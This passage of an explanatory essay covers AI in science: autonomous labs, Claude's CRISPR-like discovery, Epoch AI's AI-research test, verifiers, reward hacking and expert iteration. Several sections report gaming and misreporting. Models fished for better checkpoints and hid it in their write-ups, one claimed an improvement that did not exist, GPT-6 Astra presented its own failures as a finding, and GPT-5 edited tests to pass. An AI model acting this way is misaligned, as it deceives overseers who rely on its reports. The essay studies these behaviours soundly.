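Leeman and colleagues, including the chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reexamined the products in 2024 and concluded that none was a new material. The automatic analysis of the X-ray patterns was unreliable. The predictions also gave each element its own set of positions in the crystal, while in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials with this kind of disorder.

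Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous lab could do, but accepted that a person could analyze the patterns better. The criticism weakens the claim of discovery more than it weakens the case for the robotics. The A-Lab moved on from a target when its own analysis indicated success, so any systematic error in that analysis could lead it to count a failure as a discovery.

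There is a similar dispute about DeepMind's 2023 prediction of 2.2 million crystal structures. Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* reports that materials scientists who analyzed those compounds found them "mostly junk". That dispute is about computer predictions, while the A-Lab dispute is about the contents of samples the lab had made.

### GPT-5 in an automated biology lab

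OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a lab in Boston to make protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which mixes the contents of broken-open bacteria (the lysate) with DNA, amino acids, salts and a source of energy. They aimed to minimize the cost per gram of a standard fluorescent protein, which is easy to measure because it glows.

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the loop in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates with 78 mixtures each, and the lab tested every mixture four times. Software rejected designs the equipment could not carry out. Robots dispensed the liquids, the reactions ran for about 20 hours, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round of designs.

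| Round | Mixtures tested | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,502 | GPT-5 had only what it learned in training |
| 2 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 3,586 | Some reagents that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 3,211 | Better DNA and lysate, internet access, analysis tools, more data, a paper on the previous record |
| 5 | 4,244 | Little apart from the new results |
| 6 | 7,809 | A different way of scoring designs |

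The project took six months. Smith and colleagues count a total of 29,527 distinct mixtures, slightly more than the sum of their figures for the six rounds. R&D World reports 36,000 experiments.

The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per liter. The higher output alone would have cut the cost to about $550 per gram, roughly half of the saving. The rest came from the lower cost of the mixture, which used less lysate and DNA.

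It is hard to say how much of this GPT-5 achieved. After the third round, people switched to a different DNA design, improved how they prepared the lysate, and gave GPT-5 its new tools and data, all at the same time. Results improved sharply in the next round, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of these changes. The cost comparison also prices the improved lysate at the same rate as the earlier team's. A better test would run the mixture that held the previous record with the new DNA and lysate.

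GPT-5's training clearly contributed, because it suggested several ingredients critical to the previous record, including ribose and potassium phosphate, before it had access to the paper on that record. GPT-5 could learn about these ingredients from text, but the right amounts had to come from measurement. It left another ingredient, nicotinamide, off its list of priorities, then tried it anyway and used it in all of the best mixtures.

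Noise was a serious problem. In the first round, identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40%, according to GPT-5's notes. People adjusted the reagents so that the robots could dispense them more precisely, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. Averaging four measurements still leaves an error of about 8.5%. If 7,800 equally good mixtures had errors of that size, the highest-scoring one would look about 30% better than average by luck alone. Smith and colleagues reduced this problem by retesting the leading mixtures in larger tubes.

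Another difficulty was that the tubes let in more oxygen than the small wells where GPT-5 did most of its searching. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per liter in tubes but only 0.29 in the wells, so the search optimized a proxy for the result people cared about. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant. The experiment also used only one protein, and a mixture that suits it may not suit others.

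Robin, a system that the nonprofit FutureHouse presented in 2025, worked on a more open-ended problem: finding treatments for a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping retinal cells clear away debris. After a round of tests on cells, it suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which helped cells in a dish do this. People carried out the lab work, and nobody had shown that the drug helped patients with the disease.

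Anthropic's work on binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, shows how well a model can do the design step. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, some of Claude's designs bound several times more tightly than the best published result. Two outside firms made and tested the proteins. One of them, Adaptyv Bio, runs an automated lab that accepts protein sequences online from people or AI agents. Such a service could let a model use the results of one batch to design the next.

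### A CRISPR-like system in existing data

AI systems can also make discoveries in measurements that people made years ago and never fully examined. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that copies of Claude had found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. This was analysis rather than experiment, because the sequences were already in public databases.

In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude examine reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 of them. The search took about 21 hours.

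One of the 20, which Anthropic calls ART, combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Conventional search software sorts sequences by features people chose in advance, so it can miss anything else. Claude found the repeats by reading the DNA directly. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The ability may well come from pretraining, since detecting repetition helps a model predict almost any text.

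Afterward, Anthropic's scientists infected bacteria with one of the viruses and found that the repeats appeared as separate short RNA molecules. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what ART does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objects that the finding was not new. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Mestre's team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing, and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had also shared unpublished work with Claude, and Mestre worries that Anthropic used that work to train later models. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART.

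Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than the company suggested. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude had "only high-level direction from our scientists". But those scientists chose to search among reverse transcriptases, which excluded most of the database before Claude began. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that such systems are "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", as Recul reports.

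If the Copenhagen team's account is right, ART was not superhuman knowledge when Claude found it, even if Claude found it independently. The team's dated files could show what the team knew and when. To test whether the team's data influenced Claude, Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before the team began using Claude. If that model also found ART, the shared files were not needed to find it. If it failed, the older model might simply be less capable.

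### Machine-learning research as experiment

Machine-learning research is also experimental, although it happens entirely in software. Researchers can rarely predict from theory how well a new training method will work, so they train a model with it and measure the result.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI can do this kind of research. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method for training language models after pretraining. It compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access.

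On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye compared results at similar training times and excluded work that broke the rules of the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up reported an improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average score. In its notes, Fable 5 described the extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its extra runs in its write-up. A supervisor who read only the write-ups would have been misled, but could have found out what had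 happened from the logs.

Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but did not match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper. The models therefore had trouble both coming up with an idea and carrying it out.

This result comes from only one task. The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because Epoch AI chose a human method that was already known to work, while many human attempts to invent one presumably fail. Giving several human teams the same budget and starting point would be fairer, and would show whether 15% is poor or fairly typical.

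Some machine-learning problems have a simpler measure of success. Prime Intellect has agents try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents start with a method that takes 3,290 steps and evidence that a better one exists, since a person has claimed a result of 2,600. Most of the winning changes concern the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to adjust each weight. Even this measure depends on how strictly someone checks the results. The same starting method had qualified for the public leaderboard at 3,250 steps.

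### Cost, time and untested hypotheses

AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days, but GPT-5 completed only six rounds of protein experiments in six months. More robots would let a lab test more mixtures in each round, but they wouldn't shorten a 20-hour reaction. The reaction time matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Faster thinking helps less when experiments take up most of a project's time. If experiments take 60% of the time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project still takes 64% as long as before. Even if everything else took no time, the project would take 60% as long.

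*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. According to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from computational work to physical experiments and validation.

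The survey relies on scientists' own impressions. A growing backlog could mean that AI helps people think of more good ideas, or that it produces many plausible ideas that are not worth testing. In the first case a lab would need more equipment, and in the second it would need a better way to choose which ideas to test.

So far, scientists mostly use chatbots for work outside the lab. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate, which could add to the backlog of untested hypotheses.

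## Where answers can be checked, and where they cannot

RL, self-play, automated search and experiments all depend on some way to tell better results from worse ones. With some exceptions, they can exceed human knowledge only as far as something other than human opinion can score the result.

People can sometimes judge work they couldn't do themselves. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to build, although any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A system that learned from visitors' judgments could become a better web developer than any of those visitors. It probably wouldn't learn to keep hackers out, because visitors can't see whether a site is secure.

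A model can also solve a problem for which it has no score. *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from problems that someone can check only with extra information, such as an answer key for competition mathematics. A model can train on problems that have an answer key and then attempt one that has none. OpenAI's 2025 Olympiad system wrote its proofs in ordinary text, without mathematical software to check them.

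Such a proof can be correct without being checked, but people need a check before they can rely on it, and a system needs one to keep learning from its own results. *Survive or Collapse* showed that self-play can collapse without one. The limit therefore seems to be how well people or machines can recognize a good result, and human opinion is sometimes good enough for that.

### The verifier's law

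Wei turned this idea into the "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". A task is easy to verify in this sense if people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes only seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

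People can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a thorough set of tests lets someone check a program without reading it line by line. This preparation helps less with a claim such as "eating only bison and broccoli is healthy", which takes seconds to propose and years to test.

The evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that benchmarks without most of these properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify ones for comparison.

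Progress also depends heavily on whether solutions can be ranked. A computer can instantly check a guess at a random 20-character password, but all wrong guesses fail equally, so the failures don't show which guesses are closer. Wei notes that averaging passes and failures over many problems gives a graded score, but this doesn't help with a single open problem that the model never solves.

Ranking answers also doesn't show when to stop searching, because a record score doesn't prove that nothing better exists. This is true of Wei's example of an ideal task, finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 unit hexagons, and of AlphaEvolve's work on touching spheres.

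The speed of checking matters too. Owen and Bye's research task had a clear score, but the models fell far short of the human method. Each score required a slow and expensive training run, so the models could try far fewer ideas than AlphaEvolve does.

### Why mathematics came first

*Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), a lecture at Caltech on October 9, offers an explanation of why AI disrupted mathematics so early. Tao had planned the talk more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof" but changed it significantly because of recent events.

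He names three properties of proofs. They are objectively verifiable, since mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a correct and complete proof, even if they disagree about which problems are interesting. They are digital, so producing or checking one requires no laboratory or data from the physical world. And high-quality data is plentiful, because an enormous amount of the research literature is online.

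Wei's conditions overlap with much of this list but leave out the data. RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds, which is more likely if the model was trained on thousands of proofs. A new branch of mathematics with a perfect proof checker but no literature could meet all of Wei's conditions and still be very hard for a model to start on.

Tao adds that AI companies prioritize mathematics over other applications because of these properties, so some of mathematics' lead reflects investment. He says most problems at the current frontier remain unsolved even with massive computation. OpenAI's October release is consistent with this, since most of the company's attempts led to no published result.

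### How reliable a check has to be

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and in another 0.5% it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. RL rewards both equally. Under the idealized formula for RL with a KL penalty, training multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so once nearly every answer passes, about a third of the answers are wrong.

If the problem is much harder and the model solves it only once in a million attempts, while the rate of false passes stays at 0.5%, only about one accepted answer in 5,000 is correct. The verifier that worked tolerably on the easier problem is almost useless here. A check can help produce knowledge that nobody has only if its rate of false passes is lower than the model's success rate.

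Researchers call it reward hacking, or reward gaming, when a model earns a high score without doing what the developers wanted. No intention to cheat is necessary, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Verifiers differ greatly in how much room they leave for it:

| Check | What a pass shows | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement is not the intended one |
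| Unit tests | The program works on the tested inputs | The tests are too thin |
| Simulator | The result follows from the equations | The equations leave something out |
| Measurement | The result occurred in this setup | Noise, or a setup unlike the real use |
| Scoring guide applied by a model | The answer seems to meet the listed criteria | The list misses what matters |
| Learned judge | The answer resembles ones people preferred | Training finds answers the judge overrates |

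The order is rough. For example, a simulator gives the same result every time, but if that result conflicts with a careful measurement of the world, the measurement should take precedence.

### Proof checkers and wrong translations

Seewoo Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a proof checker establishes a formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions it uses. Someone still has to make sure that the statement means what it should. In Lean, for instance, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A translation into Lean that overlooks this can turn a hard theorem into an easy or false statement.

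*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the proof in its paper. It also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This is a worst-case result, so an expert may still be able to check a particular translation. The mismatch doesn't refute the theorem either, because a correct formal statement with a valid formal proof is true whatever argument the paper gives. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes result among formalized theorems, alongside Fermat's Last Theorem. But people who want to know why the theorem is true will read the paper, whose argument Lean may not have checked.

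Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) says that AI-generated Lean code needs some tests before people can trust it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's October release. Lean has also had a soundness bug, an error in the checker itself. About 45% of the 722 papers came with some Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had none. Three papers are too few to measure Lean's benefit, because even if Lean code made no difference, three unrelated errors would all fall among papers without it about 17% of the time.

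### Thin tests, missing physics and flattered judges

Unit tests are easier to satisfy by accident. In 2023 Liu and colleagues expanded the tests in HumanEval, a standard set of Python problems, about 80-fold, and some models' measured success rates fell by up to 29%. The extra tests exposed programs that worked only on the original inputs.

AI models can also exploit tests directly. The 2025 benchmark ImpossibleBench changes tests to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring what the user asked for. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one version, for example by editing the tests or writing special cases for them.

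Passing tests doesn't show that a program is well written, either. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story, describes how the software company Cognition built its own benchmark because existing ones gave high scores to code that passed tests but wasn't fit for a real codebase. On the hardest part of the benchmark, an earlier Claude Opus model scored around 10% and Claude Fable 5 about 30%.

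Simulators give wrong answers where their equations are incomplete. Common approximations in materials science put silicon's band gap, which determines many of its electrical properties, at about 0.6 electronvolts, while the measured value is about 1.1. A search that relied on these approximations to find materials with a particular band gap would therefore pick many wrong ones, however long it ran.

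Measurements can correct such errors. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Tao that language models could try random relationships for years, as Kepler did, as long as they had verifiable data like Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Kepler rejected one orbit for Mars because it missed Brahe's observations by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. But with enough guesses, some will fit by luck. Kepler's earlier scheme of nested Platonic solids roughly matched the spacing of the planets but was wrong. A measurement can also come from the wrong setup. GPT-5's cheapest protein mixture produced ten times as much protein in tubes as in the small wells used for most of the search.

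Scoring guides, or rubrics, break a task into items such as "states the main finding", and they tend to give too much credit for the easy ones. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the rubric items for real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, but that their work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of its test runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A rubric could give it credit for running the experiment and writing up a finding, even though the finding was wrong.

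Learned judges get worse as a system optimizes against them. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured this by letting a large reward model stand in for people and training smaller ones to imitate it. They then sampled many answers and kept the one that a smaller model liked best. The large model's score for the chosen answers followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that they fitted to the results. The true score rises until d reaches α/2β. At twice that distance, the whole gain has disappeared, although the smaller model still rates the answers highly.

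### What a correct answer leaves unchecked

Checking the final answer, even perfectly, does not verify how the model reached it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. They then measured whether the model used its written reasoning and whether anyone else could follow it.

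To measure use, they cut the reasoning off after each token and made the model answer early:

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, p_k is the probability of the model's final answer after the first k tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far p_k is from its final value. If p_k is already at its final value before the model writes anything, this "causal importance of reasoning" is zero.

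For their second measure, sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, with and without the original question. The reasoning counted as sufficient if the other model reached the same answer both times. This standard is lenient because reasoning can pass with steps missing.

Training usually made the model more accurate, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had largely settled on its answer before it began to reason. Yu and colleagues also trained copies of the model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures ended very low, these copies did slightly better than the ones that wrote out their reasoning.

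When models were trained on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model before RL, final causal importance on eight of the worst tasks rose from about 0.05 to 0.4. Rewarding sufficiency or causal importance directly also improved both measures without lowering accuracy. The experiments used small models and short puzzles, many of which the models could solve without reasoning. A model could hardly settle on a 200-page proof before writing any of it, but its explanation afterward could still leave out how it found the idea behind the proof.

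In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) says that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and often produce cryptic proofs full of unnecessary complications. Lean can verify such a proof, but in Cohn's view the proof adds little to mathematics until people understand it. Tao similarly calls problem-solving a proxy for more valuable goals, and says the proxy was largely accurate only while proofs were scarce.

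### Scoring answers that have no key

In 2025 and 2026 researchers tried to extend RL to work that no program can check. For example, Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics as rewards, having a model grade medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria written for each question. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, this beat training on a single overall rating by up to about 30%. But HealthBench also uses a model to grade answers against written criteria, so some of the gain could come from learning what such graders reward.

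For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek trained a model to grade proofs written in ordinary prose and used the grades to train another model to write proofs. The grader could give a bad proof the right grade while inventing an error to justify it, so DeepSeek also trained a model to check whether the reported errors existed. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. This approach can be used on proofs that nobody has translated into Lean, but the grader and the checker could both miss a subtle gap in a convincing argument.

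Forecasts are harder to game because events eventually score them. The usual penalty is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. A model therefore does best by giving its honest estimate. In 2025 Turtel and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters on the outcomes of such questions, and it matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy with better calibration.

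However, a single event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If events have a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 on the Brier score. It takes about 340 independent questions before that lead is twice its standard error. That is practical for elections and prices, but not for questions that take decades to resolve. Training on past events is faster, but the developer has to make sure the model hasn't read about the outcomes.

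### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

If training on mathematics and code made models better at everything, the shortage of verifiers elsewhere would matter much less, and there is some evidence that it does. In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether AI's work on real freelance projects, such as architecture and video, is as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the success rate rose from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges from his own use that Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He says its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

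These gains are real, but they don't show that skill carried over. The newer agents on the Remote Labor Index also had better software around them. Companies could have trained their models directly on similar work, with rubrics or human ratings, and they don't publish enough about their training to rule this out. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

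Progress is uneven even among checkable subjects. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months, the best models went from struggling at a strategy video game, where the rules decide who wins, to winning over 90% of runs. But when Epoch AI tested models on its own work in October, they did worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones such as coding.

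In November 2026 Epoch AI repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. This result slightly understates the models' ability, because Epoch AI had already removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's overall benchmark index. The gap suggests that skill on benchmarks only partly carries over to these tasks, or that Anthropic trained more on this kind of work.

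The models' weaknesses in research were mostly in judgment. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also ranked their own output above better work by people, which would make them poor judges for training later models on the same tasks.

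## Writing discoveries back into the model's weights

When AlphaEvolve breaks a record, the weights of the language model that wrote the winning code don't change. Developers can update the weights by training the model on the results of a slow process, such as search or long reasoning. They run the process, keep the results that a verifier accepts, train the model to produce them directly, and repeat with the improved model, so each round starts from better first guesses.

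### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber called this loop expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). The tree search is the "expert", and the network that learns from it is the "apprentice". They developed the method independently of AlphaGo Zero, which works in much the same way, and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board.

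After imitating a plain search, the network played about as well as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. Using the network to guide the search helped much more, and the guided search beat plain search in 97% of games. The network made the search about half as fast, but doubling the number of simulations in a plain search gave a win rate of only 56%.

The loop of search and training improves the network only while search finds better moves than the network would choose alone.

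### Amplification and distillation

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, saw a more general method in AlphaGo Zero. The first step, amplification, calls a model many times to get a better answer than one call would give. The second, distillation, trains the model to give that better answer in a single call. In Go, amplification is done by tree search. When no program can score the answers to a question, a person could do the amplification by breaking the question into parts, giving the parts to copies of the model, and combining their answers.

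*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested this on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written program took the person's place. At first the model answered at random, so it could learn only the questions that the program could answer alone. It then learned questions one step harder, and so on. It learned almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, and needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to break questions down, while the other model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

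The program always broke questions down correctly, so the experiments don't show whether people could do the same for real questions. The loop also has no outside score to correct its mistakes, and Christiano agreed in a comment on the 2017 post that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense.

### Learning from reasoning that reached the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the loop to reasoning in words. They started with a few worked examples, thousands of questions with known answers, and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. In each round of rejection fine-tuning, GPT-J wrote out its reasoning for the questions, and the researchers trained it on the reasoning that ended in correct answers. At first, GPT-J added two-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums with up to five digits right, compared with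 76.3% for a model trained on the answers without reasoning.

Like RL, the basic loop stalls when the model solves no new problems. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the correct answer, asking for reasoning that led to it, and then training on that reasoning as if there had been no hint. This method requires known answers, so it can't help with an open problem.

DeepSeek used a larger version of the method for its R1 model in 2025. It collected about 600,000 reasoning samples from a model it had already trained with RL, retrained the base model on them, and then ran another round of RL.

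### How AlphaProof learned to prove theorems

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of the loop in mathematics. AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network reads the current state of a Lean proof, proposes next steps, and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries these steps in Lean. If a step splits the goal into several parts, the search has to prove all of them.

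DeepMind first trained the network on human work, pretraining it on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics and then fine-tuning it on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. RL needed far more formal problems than people had written, so a Gemini model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. The translator was right on the first try for only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems. But even a mistranslated problem can be useful practice, because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove it.

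During RL, AlphaProof spent less time on problems that it always or never solved. The steps of each proof or disproof that Lean accepted went into the training data, and failed attempts had no effect on the network. One-tenth of each training batch still came from the human proofs.

RL took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), and the translations took another 100,000. The training made later searches much more efficient. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations, while earlier versions could not solve that many even with far more search.

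### Practicing on variants of a hard problem

When search alone fails, AlphaProof can keep learning while it works on a problem. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of related Lean statements, including simpler cases, generalizations, possible lemmas and analogies. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on these variants and the original problem, using the same RL loop as before. The variants give it easier versions of the problem to learn from, which research problems usually lack.

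The method solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad, after two to three days of training on each. One of them was a problem that only five human contestants had solved. Both combinatorics problems remained unsolved. These are AlphaProof's results on larger sets of past problems, with the average computation per problem:

| Method | Computation | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
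|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues say that this training often solves problems that more search alone would not. The table doesn't show that, because training used 50 TPU-days per problem, 100 times as much computation as the 12 TPU-hours used for search. A fair comparison would also give search 50 TPU-days per problem. On the Olympiad problems, each tenfold increase in computation added four or five percentage points, whether AlphaProof used it for search or for training.

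### Updating weights during a single search

TTT-Discover combines this idea with AlphaEvolve's kind of search. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) started with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. For each problem, the model makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, and many attempts build on earlier solutions. RL updates the model's weights after every round. The 25,600 attempts cost about $500 per problem.

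Ordinary RL tries to raise the average reward, but a search for a record needs only one excellent answer. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by

w = exp(βR) / E[exp(βR)]

where R is its reward, E is the average over attempts from the same starting point, and β controls how strongly the best ones dominate. An attempt becomes more likely if w is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1, leaving aside a penalty for moving away from the original model.

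Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1.1. Their average is 0.775, so ordinary RL would reinforce the two middling attempts by 0.225 each and the best by only slightly more, 0.325. With β at 30, TTT-Discover's weights are about 0, 0.18, 0.18 and 3.64, so it reinforces only the best attempt.

TTT-Discover found an upper bound of 0.380876 for Erdős's minimum overlap problem, better than AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. But 25,600 independent attempts by the same model, without weight updates, reached 0.380906 and also beat AlphaEvolve. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model or the number of attempts. On the second autocorrelation inequality, TTT-Discover reached 0.959 and fell short of AlphaEvolve's 0.961.

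Weight updates mattered more in a contest to write the fastest code for a calculation on a graphics processor. These times are in microseconds:

| Version | Best time |
|---|---|
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| TTT-Discover | 1,203 |
| Builds on earlier solutions, no weight updates | 2,061 |
| Builds on earlier solutions, updates for average reward | 1,986 |
| TTT-Discover's updates, but every attempt starts from scratch | 5,274 |
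| 25,600 independent attempts | 5,352 |

Building on earlier solutions accounted for most of the improvement, but only the version that also updated the weights to favor the best attempts beat the human record. Updating the weights to increase average reward barely helped. These appear to be single runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

TTT-Discover needs graded scores, so it can't yet work on problems where an attempt only passes or fails. Updating a very large model for each problem can also take a lot of compute. The method in *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) instead trains a small model to suggest high-level changes and leaves the larger model that writes the solutions unchanged.

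### How much information a reward carries

The entropy formula for experiments also applies to rewards. If a model succeeds with probability p, one pass-or-fail attempt provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The average is low when success is rare, because failure is what one would expect. A rare success is much more informative:

| Success rate | Average bits per attempt | Bits from a success |
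|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 19.9 |

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that models gain about 3 bits of information per token during most of pretraining. An RL attempt may take 10,000 to more than a million tokens to provide at most one bit. The essay suggests that RL therefore makes models much better at the tasks they train on, but adds less breadth than pretraining did.

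When a model trains on one of its own kept solutions, the new information is that the solution passed. At 3 bits per token, a 10,000-token solution would contain 30,000 bits, but most of those bits describe wording the model was already likely to produce. The 30,000-bit figure could be a reasonable estimate if a different model wrote the solution.

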